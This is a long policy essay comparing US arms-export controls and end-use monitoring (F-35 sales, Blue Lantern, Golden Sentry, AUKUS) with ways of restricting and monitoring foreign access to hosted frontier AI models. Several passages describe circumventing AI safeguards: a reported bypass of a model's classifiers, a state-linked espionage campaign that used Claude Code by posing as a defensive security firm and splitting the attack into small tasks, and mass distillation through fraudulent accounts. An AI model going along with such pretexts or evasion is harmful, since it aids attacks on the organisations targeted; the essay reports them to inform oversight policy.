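Turkey now wants to buy 40 F-35s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026). A law of December 2019 forbids the transfer, but the administration can waive the ban 90 days after certifying that Turkey has given up the S-400, has credibly assured the United States that it won't reacquire the system, and has not bought other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35. The United States has also had sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency since December 2020. In July 2026 President Trump promised to lift them and told reporters that "certainly we would consider" selling the jets. According to one media report, Turkey may be talking with Russia about reselling the S-400 to the Emirates. Israel and Greece have raised concerns about an F-35 sale, and Congress is divided.

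Turkish suppliers gave Turkey a little protection that a user of hosted AI lacks. Washington had to find new factories before it could do without Turkey entirely, whereas a developer that closes a foreign customer's account mainly loses the fees. Turkey also knows what it must do to return, while the June directive gave allied governments no list of conditions to meet.

### How Canada, Britain and Australia earned lighter controls

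Canadian firms have long been able to receive many American defence articles without an individual licence. In 1999 the State Department narrowed this exemption because some goods had been re-exported from Canada without American approval. Canada then changed its law to require firms that handle controlled goods to register with the government and screen the staff who work with those goods. Washington restored most of the exemption in 2001.

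Britain and Australia also had to change their laws before they obtained a similar exemption in 2024 under AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. The exemption applies only to companies and agencies that the governments have enrolled as authorised users, and the more sensitive items, which are on an Excluded Technology List, remain under the ordinary licensing rules.

In *Retooling U.S Arms Cooperation for a More Dangerous World*, Greenwalt (2025) told a Senate committee that, because of the list, the exemption mainly benefits older or less important technology. The exemption also leaves in place the conditions attached to government sales, which surprised some British and Australian officials. Greenwalt, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, would go further and have the Pentagon decide in advance which systems each close ally may buy. He complains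 that a NATO country now goes through the same steps as Zambia or Ecuador every time it wants something.

In both cases the allied government accepted obligations that its own courts could enforce, and Washington trusted that country's companies more as a result. The AUKUS arrangement also combines tests of the country, the particular user and the technology. This would suit AI models better than the F-35's classes, which depend on the country alone.

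### What a supplier can vary

The supplier of a hosted model can decide which countries and users get access, when, for what purposes and to which capabilities. Britain is reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries, according to a mid-2026 article from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. The article suggests instead limiting the most powerful models to national security agencies or vetted organisations, and only for defence. OpenAI already does something like this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gives users different levels of access depending on who they are and what they want to do.

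A supplier can check a user's identity more easily than their purpose. A request to find the flaw in server software looks the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. A developer can ask customers to list the systems they own and then search its logs for requests about other systems, but it needs the right to read those logs.

Governments can also approve purposes in advance. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, Sofi (2026) proposes this for allied use of the US government's supercomputers. Officials would pre-approve work on agreed defence priorities such as autonomous systems, review exploratory research case by case, and notify Congress of the largest allocations.

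Delay can be a serious restriction even though the ally eventually gets the same model, because AI models go out of date quickly. A two-month delay matters much less for a fighter that stays in service for 30 years. The United States Studies Centre notes that Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview. Anthropic invited Australian organisations on 2 June, one week before it released Mythos 5, so Australia waited for almost the whole period in which Mythos Preview was the company's strongest available model.

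### One model, several versions

A developer can offer customers different capabilities without training a separate model for each. It trains the model to decline some requests, and it runs classifiers that check requests and may also check the model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the service can refuse it or send it to a weaker model. The developer can switch these checks on or off for each account. For example, a security engineer at an approved bank who asks how to break into a test server might get a full analysis, while a member of the public who sends the same words gets a refusal.

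Weapons makers usually have to build the difference between domestic and export versions into the hardware. The United States has sold Abrams tanks abroad without the depleted-uranium armour fitted to its own. Since the late 1990s, Congress has barred exports of the F-22, a stealth fighter that is older than the F-35 and in some respects superior. The F-35 is a partial exception because foreign air forces buy the same basic variants as American ones and are restricted mostly in what they may test or modify.

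A foreign buyer cannot improve an Abrams tank's armour just by using the tank differently. But a user who gets round a hosted model's safeguards may obtain the capability that the developer meant to withhold, which was the worry behind the Amazon report on Fable 5. So a restricted version of an AI model depends on strong safeguards to stay restricted. Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks for honest users, as Anthropic found with its new classifier.

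### "Export-grade intelligence"

Chicago Policy Review argues that Washington is moving towards "export-grade intelligence", in which different countries get different versions of the same American models. During the Cold War, the United States restricted sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc because commercial goods could change the military balance. Afterwards it let most technology spread, which enriched American companies and made other countries depend on American platforms. On this view, spreading the best AI is riskier because China can copy what it learns from the models or use them directly, but selling weaker models widely still brings America money and influence. The obvious policy is therefore to sell ordinary models widely and keep the strongest under controls that Washington can tighten or withdraw.

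The article acknowledges that arms exporters have sometimes kept the best equipment for themselves and given allies good but more controlled alternatives. With hosted models, Washington and the provider could also keep adjusting the restrictions after delivery. The article expects that close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would then bargain for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees against being cut off, while other countries would get weaker versions and less notice of withdrawal. It expects these differences to reflect how much the United States trusts its allies and to affect how much they trust the United States.

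Some of this has already happened. Only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in July, so a British bank and an American bank could get different capabilities from the same weights because of their nationality. But there is little sign so far of a ranking of foreign countries that puts, say, Japan above India. Anthropic's invitations in June went to organisations in both countries.

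The prediction also depends on American models staying well ahead. The article acknowledges that Washington's control weakens once capabilities spread beyond American companies, and that foreign and open models will give some users an alternative. If an openly published model can do most of what the withheld version does, the export-grade model will mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

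### Is nationality a good guide to risk?

Chandler's article on the F-35 gives good reasons to doubt a ranking based on how close an ally each buyer is. Turkey was a founding partner but still became a security problem. Israel has the most freedom of any foreign operator, but the United States has rebuked it several times for selling advanced military equipment to countries such as China and Russia. Chandler concludes that F-35 legislation should stop using Israel's military edge as a test and examine closely whether a sale would expose the technology, whoever the buyer is. Officials would still assess each government, but by its conduct rather than by how close an ally it is.

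In two of Chandler's other cases, the offenders were American and would have passed a test of nationality. ITT tried to save money on military night-vision research by sending components and classified specifications to firms in Singapore, China and Britain, and had to pay a $100 million fine. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, shared technical data from a US Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students and received a four-year prison sentence.

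The test is even weaker for hosted AI because the developer often cannot tell who is using an account. A hostile intelligence service could steal a login from a firm in an approved country more easily than an F-35 from an air base.

The argument for ranking by country is that governments can make and enforce promises to one another. An allied government can pass a law, inspect a firm, and prosecute an employee who leaks, and it can lose its privileges if it does none of these things. A foreign supplier has no such power over an individual researcher in Osaka or Lyon. The Canadian case supports this, because Washington pressured one government and that government tightened the rules for all its firms.

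Vetting people one at a time is also slow. Sofi notes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers on joint projects are vetted twice. Family or educational ties to countries of concern cause further delays. If two such close allies have not solved these problems for a few defence scientists, a developer is unlikely to solve them for every employee of every foreign bank.

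The argument from enforcement is convincing when the supplier hands over the product itself. A developer that delivers weights to an ally's data centre depends on the ally's government to guard the machines and punish anyone who copies the weights, so the quality of that government matters a great deal. With hosted access, the developer can enforce many of its own conditions by monitoring the account and closing it if necessary. The customer's nationality still matters somewhat, because some governments can force a local firm to share its access, but it need not be the first criterion.

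### Four applicants

Suppose four imaginary organisations ask for access to a hosted model that finds software flaws and has fewer safeguards. A British start-up wants to search other companies' products for flaws and will not name its investors. Japan's cyber defence agency wants to protect government networks. A Turkish bank with a good security record wants to repair its own payment software. A Saudi telecoms company wants to test its own network, which runs on Chinese equipment that the model supplier's advisers distrust.

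A supplier that ranks by country might give the stronger version to users in close allies and the public version to everyone else. One that ranks by user and purpose would look at the applicant's ownership and security, and at the systems the applicant wants to examine.

| Applicant | Ranked by country | Ranked by user and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| British start-up | Stronger version | Public version until it names its owners and gets permission from the companies whose products it tests |
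| Japanese cyber agency | Stronger version | Stronger version |
| Turkish bank | Public version | Stronger version, for its own software only |
| Saudi telecoms company | Public version | Public version until it can show that its access is secure |

The two methods give the same result for the Japanese agency and the Saudi company, although under a country ranking the Saudi company would be refused even after it had replaced its equipment. The country ranking does worse on the other two. Under it, a firm with unknown owners gets a powerful hacking tool, while a Turkish bank that wants to fix its own systems is refused. Those fixes would also benefit banks in other countries that exchange payments with it.

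The second method takes more work, so a sensible supplier would use the first to reduce that work. British authorities can find out who owns the start-up far more easily than an American developer can, and they have a strong reason to help if other British firms' access depends on it. The Turkish bank is harder to check from outside, but the developer can limit the bank's account to named systems and close it if requests go beyond them.

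The answer changes if the bank asks for the weights. It might have a good reason, such as a law requiring customers' payment records to stay in the country. But the developer could no longer see the bank's requests or close its account, and an employee could steal a copy. The bank's record would matter less than whether Turkey could be relied on to prevent or punish the theft, and a cautious supplier would probably refuse.

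## Can a supplier check what an ally does with a weapon or a model?

The imaginary Turkish bank would be a riskier customer with a copy of the weights than with an account, because the supplier could no longer see what the bank did with the model. Arms suppliers have always had this problem, so they use end-use monitoring, which means checking that the buyer holds, uses and guards an exported item as it promised.

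A supplier can monitor custody (whether the missile is still in the bunker where the buyer said it would be) or conduct (whether the buyer used it lawfully). American inspectors mostly check custody. A company that hosts an AI model is in nearly the opposite position, because it keeps the weights and its logs record in detail what customers did.

### Blue Lantern

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Checks usually start with officials comparing the parties on an export application with a watch list of about 295,000 entities, and a match may lead them to order a check. Embassy staff then find out whether the buyer exists, really ordered the goods and can store them safely. They can do this before the department grants the licence, before the goods ship or after they arrive.

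The department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the latest annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials also reviewed 173,514 watch-list matches that year, about 440 for every check they started.

The department closed more than 350 cases, and 27 per cent were unfavourable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reported that the share had been more than a third in 2024. In 55 cases somebody refused to cooperate. In 29, officials had damaging information about the foreign party or judged it unreliable. In 20 they could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not establish that the foreign party existed. An unfavourable result can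 lead the department to refuse the licence, remove a company from it, or refer the case for enforcement.

Officials choose cases that already look suspicious, so the 27 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many American weapons go astray. The regional rates are even less reliable. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, or about 16 cases. The causes of unfavourable results are more informative. They mostly concern who the buyer is and whether the goods arrived, rather than what anyone did with a weapon afterwards.

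### Golden Sentry

The Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives away. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency runs it, and the agency's manual, *End Use Monitoring*, sets out the steps. Monitoring starts when the recipient takes ownership of a weapon and continues until the recipient disposes of it. American military staff posted to the embassy do most of the monitoring.

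Most items get routine checks. The staff must record at least one observation a quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes officials who looked over some helicopters under maintenance and then filled in the form. Such checks sometimes reveal possible violations. One official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the buyer had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

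Sensitive items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, get enhanced checks. For most of them, American inspectors must certify the storage site before the United States may deliver. The military service supplying the items sends their serial numbers to a central database before shipment. Every year embassy staff count the items against those numbers and inspect the locks, fences and guards. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. The buyer must also report each missile it fires. For a few items the United States adds stricter measures, such as keeping them in American custody, at the buyer's expense.

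Close allies do some of this checking themselves. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand account for their American encryption equipment under their own rules, while American staff or contractors check such equipment in most other countries.

If embassy staff find a possible violation, they must report it at once to the State Department, which investigates. The law requires the department to tell Congress promptly when a substantial violation may have occurred, and immediately when an unauthorised transfer has occurred. A country that commits a substantial violation can lose its right to further American weapons until the President is satisfied that the violation has stopped and will not recur.

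### Ukraine and Israel

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made ordinary inspections impossible. The American embassy in Kyiv closed, and thousands of sensitive items went to units at the front. DSCA changed its rules that December to let a partner at war count its own stock and report the results, and the United States and Ukraine agreed to use barcode scanners.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that inventories were overdue for 60 per cent of the sensitive items, worth $1 billion, in June 2023. By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12 per cent, worth $200 million, even though the total value of the sensitive items had grown from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own reports, so the United States now relies partly on information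 from the country it is checking.

The inspector general found a worse gap in the records of weapons that other allies had passed on to Ukraine with American consent. The database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of them. The Pentagon and the State Department had no agreement on notifying the embassy offices in the donor country and Ukraine about these transfers.

By June 2026 the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons it had given Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). The finding is reassuring about black markets, but officials do not count battlefield capture as diversion, so it does not rule out Russian troops capturing a Javelin and taking it apart.

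American officials had better physical access in Israel, but their records still got worse during the war in Gaza. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the sensitive items there, down from 69 per cent before the war, according to an inspector general's audit published in December 2025 (Noury, 2025, *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*). Between October 2023 and April 2024 officials also failed to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already taken much of the equipment into operations. The auditors blamed staff shortages as well as the war. It seems that monitoring is weakest when the buyer is fighting, which is also when misuse and loss are most likely.

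### What happens after a violation

Checks are of limited use if nobody acts on what they find. GAO found that the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations of arms agreements in February 2025. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress, and it could not show that it had decided either way on most of the rest. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the department for more than three years.

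In one case, an adversary obtained American equipment that included an anti-tank missile. The tracker marked the case closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that a partner had given an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation. While the 12 incidents that GAO chose to study closely were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned.

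The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including calls for clear rules on what embassies should report and how to investigate it. In September 2026, GAO still named oversight of security assistance as one of two areas at the department that needed prompt attention, according to the website Legis1 (2026).

Unlawful use is harder to catch than loss. GAO concluded in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect unlawful use, and two years later the Pentagon and the State Department were still planning to study the question. An annual count can show that 40 of 200 missiles are gone and that the buyer reported firing 40, but not what they hit. Officials learned of 12 of the 158 incidents from news reports or social media. In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for reports that American weapons had harmed civilians, but it starts only after someone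 outside the monitoring system makes a report.

Diplomacy also discourages enforcement. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. The staff who check the buyer often also manage its arms purchases and have to work with its officers every week.

### The 2026 changes to enhanced checks

*Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 6 February, gave the Pentagon 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced checks. It also set up a group from the State, Defense and Commerce departments to coordinate monitoring. The order described the process for approving onward transfers as "onerous" and called for a plan to reduce it.

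DSCA rewrote its manual on 13 May. A military service that wants enhanced checks on an item now needs the signature of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian official. *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (DSCA, 2026) requires the service to consider the risk that an adversary would learn a critical technical secret or compromise the item's encryption, and the risk that terrorists or insurgents could easily carry off and hide the item. Each service must also review its list every year, and the manual gives a procedure for moving items down to routine checks.

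DSCA presents the changes as strengthening the programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) instead refers to finding "efficiencies" and cutting bureaucracy. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the second description more weight. Its *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order mostly implies less regulation, and that the promised transparency serves sellers and buyers rather than public oversight. Both descriptions could be right, since a shorter list might let a small staff count the most dangerous items properly. The effect will depend on how many items the services remove, and the list is not public.

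None of the three dangers concerns unlawful use, so the reform keeps the programme's emphasis on custody. A frontier model's weights would probably meet the first test, and arguably the third, because a thief could carry them out on a few drives.

Some reformers would rather check an ally's system of controls than its weapons. The AUKUS exemption already works partly this way. Embree and Fein would extend it to more allies in tiers, judging each country on factors such as its export laws, security clearances and cyber defences. They would vet countries continuously, set renewal dates as for a security clearance, and withdraw privileges from any country that stopped meeting its obligations. This would avoid many inspections, but the US government would learn of failures later, and perhaps only from the ally.

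### What the host of a model can see

A company that hosts a model can start by finding out who the customer is, as Blue Lantern does. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies more than half owned by firms from countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. These checks can stop buyers who are careless or honest about who they are, but a determined buyer can borrow an identity or set up a shell company, as arms smugglers do.

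After that, a model's host can monitor use much more closely than an arms supplier can. An embassy officer may see a helicopter once a quarter, with the owner's permission. The host receives every request, with the account and time attached, and needs no one's permission to see it. If the host discovers a new kind of misuse, it can search its stored logs for earlier cases. It also learns how well its model works. *US should track partner feedback on their use of America's legacy equipment* (Hill, 2025) reports that the Pentagon does not systematically collect information on how the surplus weapons it gives away perform.

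Nobody can read millions of conversations, so the host uses classifiers to flag suspicious ones. But a single request often looks innocent. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. They had told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks. Anthropic noticed the pattern in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing and closing the accounts. A host can therefore reconstruct much of what a user did, but it may do so only after some of the damage is done.

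The logs also record only what the customer sends to the model and what the model sends back. Suppose an allied police force asks a model to transcribe and summarise a thousand phone calls. The request looks the same whether or not a judge approved the wiretaps. To find out, the host would need an audit, in which the customer shows its warrants, its list of authorised users and its own records of what it did with the summaries. A host can write a right of audit into the contract, but it would then, like embassy staff, have to ask a valued customer for papers the customer may not want to show.

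Logs of a model's use therefore give a supplier much more evidence of an ally's conduct than a count of missiles does, but that evidence isn't conclusive. Logs are most useful when the request itself is harmful, such as when a user asks for help breaking into a named company's network, and least useful when the harm depends on what the customer does with an ordinary answer.

### Customers who refuse to be watched

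Close monitoring gives a defence ministry or spy agency a reason not to buy a model. An intelligence service's questions would show a foreign company whom the service is watching and what it doesn't know. A ministry that used a model to search its own networks for flaws would give the company hosting the model a list of its weaknesses. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also compel American companies to hand over data they hold, even when the data are stored abroad. An ally that trusts the company might therefore still not want its questions within reach of another government.

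Commercial customers have similar worries. In 2025, OpenAI usually kept business customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A host that keeps no logs can still screen each request as it arrives, but it cannot review past use.

Some arrangements fall in between. The host could run the model in the ally's own country with staff the ally has cleared. The ally could hold the logs and let the host see only the alerts, or a count of them. Each gives the host less information about how the ally uses the model, and the ally still has to trust that the host's software does only what the contract says.

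An ally that finds none of them acceptable will ask for the weights, and the supplier will again have to rely on inspections and promises. The supplier could borrow much from Golden Sentry. Inspectors could certify the data centre before delivery, as they certify a missile store, then visit every year to check who has administrator rights and read usage records that the machines had sealed against tampering.

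An enhanced check relies mainly on counting weapons by serial number, which would not work for model weights. An inspector can notice that a Stinger is missing, but copying the weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to focus on whether a copy could have left, by examining the network connections, the storage devices and the people with access. Even a thorough inspection could only make theft less likely, not prove that none had happened.

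### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the matter.

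On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

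Here a company enforced limits on end use, and it acted about seven weeks after the report appeared, while the State Department had left cases open for years. Microsoft could see how much storage and which services the customer was buying, and it could stop selling them without recalling anything.

Microsoft, however, learned of the problem from journalists, not from its own monitoring. In May 2025 it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The cut-off may also have changed little for the people under surveillance. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A supplier that enforces its terms alone can stop the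 misuse of its own services, but the customer can take its data to a competitor.

### Diversion without moving anything

Weapons inspectors worry about diversion, meaning that an item ends up with someone the supplier never approved. With a hosted model, an unapproved user can gain the capability through an account, the model's answers or rented chips, even if the weights stay where they are.

One report traced the June 2026 directive to a foreign telecoms company's access to Anthropic's models, but the public record does not confirm this. The only specific problem Anthropic has discussed is the bypass in the Amazon report, and the classifier it built in response would not stop the wrong customer from holding an account. The letter's reference to foreign military intelligence and the American-only return of Mythos 5 fit the telecoms story better, but they would also fit a general fear of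 foreign access. If a telecoms company was the cause, closing its account would have been a much narrower remedy than barring every foreigner.

A rival can also make an imperfect copy of a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese developer DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

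Arms agreements forbid the buyer to pass on "derivatives" of a weapon without consent, and a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, is a clear example. But no single answer breaks the rule, so the host has to notice when thousands of accounts are asking related questions and then decide which of them belong to an allied university with a large research project.

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them in another country's data centre and train its models there. The Commerce Department brought a rule on such rentals into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies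 based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

The rule defines "significant" by the chips' total rated performance. The threshold is 12 million units, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is a small number for a company training a frontier model. Sites that share their work over a network count as one data centre. The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

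An operator in a friendly country now has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, measure how much computing power they use, and perhaps keep them on separate machines. Blue Lantern checks cover the same questions, but here a private company in an allied state has to ask them about its own clients on behalf of the US government. Because the control applies to the chips, the US government does not need to decide whether renting out a computer is itself an export.

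The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore has ordered the F-35. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. So the United States now oversees the chips in an ally's data centre much more closely than any model an American company might install there.

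## What happens to an ally's aircraft, or its AI, when updates stop?

An ally's F-35s can fall behind when data, parts or software arrive late, even if the ally keeps every promise about storage and use. Users of a hosted AI model have a different problem, because the developer changes the model whether or not they are ready. If an ally receives the model's weights instead, its copy stays the same while other models improve.

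### What mission data files do

Mission data files specify what the F-35's sensors search for and how they recognise what they find. When the aircraft picks up a radar signal, its computers compare the signal with the files and show the pilot the likely source, such as a particular Russian missile battery or a friendly ship. Planners also use the data to plot routes that avoid air defences, as Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) explain in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

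Each jet carries a bundle of these files, called a mission data load, for one part of the world. The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes a load for each region where American forces might fight, plus one for tests and training, according to the 2019 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

F-35s and other aircraft record the signals they detect, and engineers in the United States study the recordings after the aircraft land. If the engineers find something new and important, they rewrite the files and send them to the squadrons. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the wing responsible, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* that air forces used to update the files only once or twice a year.

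The work takes much longer when the jet gets a new software version. In 2017 the laboratory needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified load for the version then entering service, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Better tools arrived in 2018, and by 2024 the squadron that does the work had halved the production time for US Marine Corps jets. Fenner would not say how long an update now takes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that modern electronic warfare requires responses to new signals within days or even hours.

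Testing is also difficult. In 2019 each of the laboratory's two test lines could produce eight high-quality simulated radar signals at once, fewer than the 16 to 20 recommended by the F-35 programme's own study. DOT&E concluded that engineers could not recreate the dense air defences a pilot would face in a war with a well-armed enemy.

An F-35 with old data files can still fly and fight, but its pilot knows less about nearby threats. During patrols near NATO's eastern border after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an American pilot knew from intelligence reports that a Russian SA-20 missile system was in the area, but the jet did not identify it. The SA-20 may have been using a radar mode reserved for war. The aircraft flagged the unknown object, ground crews updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The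 F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, retells the incident to explain why Lockheed Martin is testing AI to identify such threats. In its test, engineers retrained an AI model within minutes to recognise a new signal and reloaded it for the next flight, although the company has not disclosed how long the whole process took.

How fast the files go out of date therefore depends on the enemy. A year-old file may be nearly as good as a new one on a routine patrol but dangerously incomplete on the first night of a war, when the other side switches on radar modes that nobody has recorded.

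### The allied laboratories at Eglin

Some allies write their own files. Britain and Australia equally fund a shared laboratory at Eglin, which has produced files since June 2018, according to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). It is next door to the American laboratory, and Norway and Italy have a laboratory nearby, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). Canada helped found the British-Australian laboratory, left when it reconsidered buying the F-35, and returned after committing to the jet in 2023. An American unit called the Partner Support Complex programmes and tests files for allied customers at their expense.

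The shared laboratory lets its members decide which threats matter most and write files for missions that the United States may not be planning. An official quoted by Janes said it allows the three countries to change their data quickly for "sovereign missions". But the laboratory is on an American base, and the American limits on foreign testing apply to its members. The laboratory also needs new equipment whenever the F-35's computers change. The Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $106.94 million contract to prepare it for the next generation of upgrades, so the allies rely on an American company for the tools they use to work independently.

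The laboratory's staff also cannot rewrite the software that runs the aircraft. They would need the source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and edit. Britain spent years arguing over it.

### The British dispute over sovereignty

Britain had contributed $2 billion, but by 2006 its ministers feared that American limits on technology transfer would leave it unable to repair or improve its own aircraft. On 14 March Lord Drayson, the defence procurement minister, told Congress that Britain would not join the next phase without the technology it needed. Australian officials gave the same warning, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

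Drayson called his aim "operational sovereignty", which the Ministry of Defence defined as control over essential aspects of the aircraft, including the ability to operate, maintain and repair it and to fit it into British operations, according to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*. FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty* reports that Britain particularly wanted to make urgent upgrades based on what it learned from flying the jet.

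On 26 May 2006, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed on the principle that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and so keep operational sovereignty over it (Bush and Blair, 2006, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair*). Both governments also promised to protect the jet's sensitive technology. The statement did not mention source code, and it left officials to work out the details.

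In December the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government to put most of its F-35 effort and money into a "Plan B" if the United States did not provide firm guarantees by the end of the year. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme, FlightGlobal reported. Drayson signed the agreement on 12 December, saying he had received "the necessary assurances" from the United States.

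In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, the American official who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to anyone, including the eight countries that had helped to pay for development. It would instead set up a reprogramming facility and distribute upgrades from there. Reports at the time described this as backtracking on the 2006 deal, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*.

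Whether it was a retreat depends on what Drayson's assurances contained. The public text promised the ability to upgrade the aircraft, and a country could have that ability without the source code if the supplier made the changes it asked for. Britain also had a reason not to press the point. The US Senate was then considering a treaty that would ease defence trade with Britain well beyond the F-35, and a congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) thought a British snub over the source code would make London look ungrateful.

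### What Britain has now

Britain now uses the term "freedom of action" to mean being able to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses. *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that four of the five facilities needed for this were working: the shared laboratory at Eglin, a training centre, an operations centre, and a hangar for repairing the jet and restoring its stealth coating.

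The missing facility would check that each jet is still hard to detect on radar. The ministry approved a £151 million budget for it in 2016 and planned to open it in 2021. It then halted construction for three years to save £82 million, and does not expect to have the facility until the 2030s. Until then, it plans to send two jets a year to a similar site in Italy.

The auditors also found that Britain still depends on the American-led programme for aircraft, support and upgrades. For example, the Meteor air-to-air missile is already in service, but Britain needs the programme's laboratories and test aircraft before its F-35s can carry it. The programme gave this work low priority, and Meteor, which Britain wanted on the jet by December 2024, is now due in the early 2030s. Britain has much less control over when its F-35s are upgraded than over where it sends them.

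The supplier is not responsible for all of this. In 2024 British F-35s were able to fly at least one of their missions for only about half as much of the time as the ministry's target, and the auditors blamed a shortage of British engineers as well as a worldwide shortage of parts. An ally with guaranteed access can still fail to hire the people needed to use it.

### Spare parts, ALIS and late software

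The US government owns the shared pool of F-35 spare parts, including those stored at RAF Marham in Britain. Britain takes ownership of a part only when it fits the part to an aircraft. Between October 2024 and January 2025, a lack of parts grounded British jets at a rate more than two-thirds above the programme's target. In April 2025, when Britain was sending a carrier group to sea and had a high priority for parts, it met its own target for aircraft able to fly at least one mission. Auditors doubted that this would last once the deployment ended and other countries moved up the queue.

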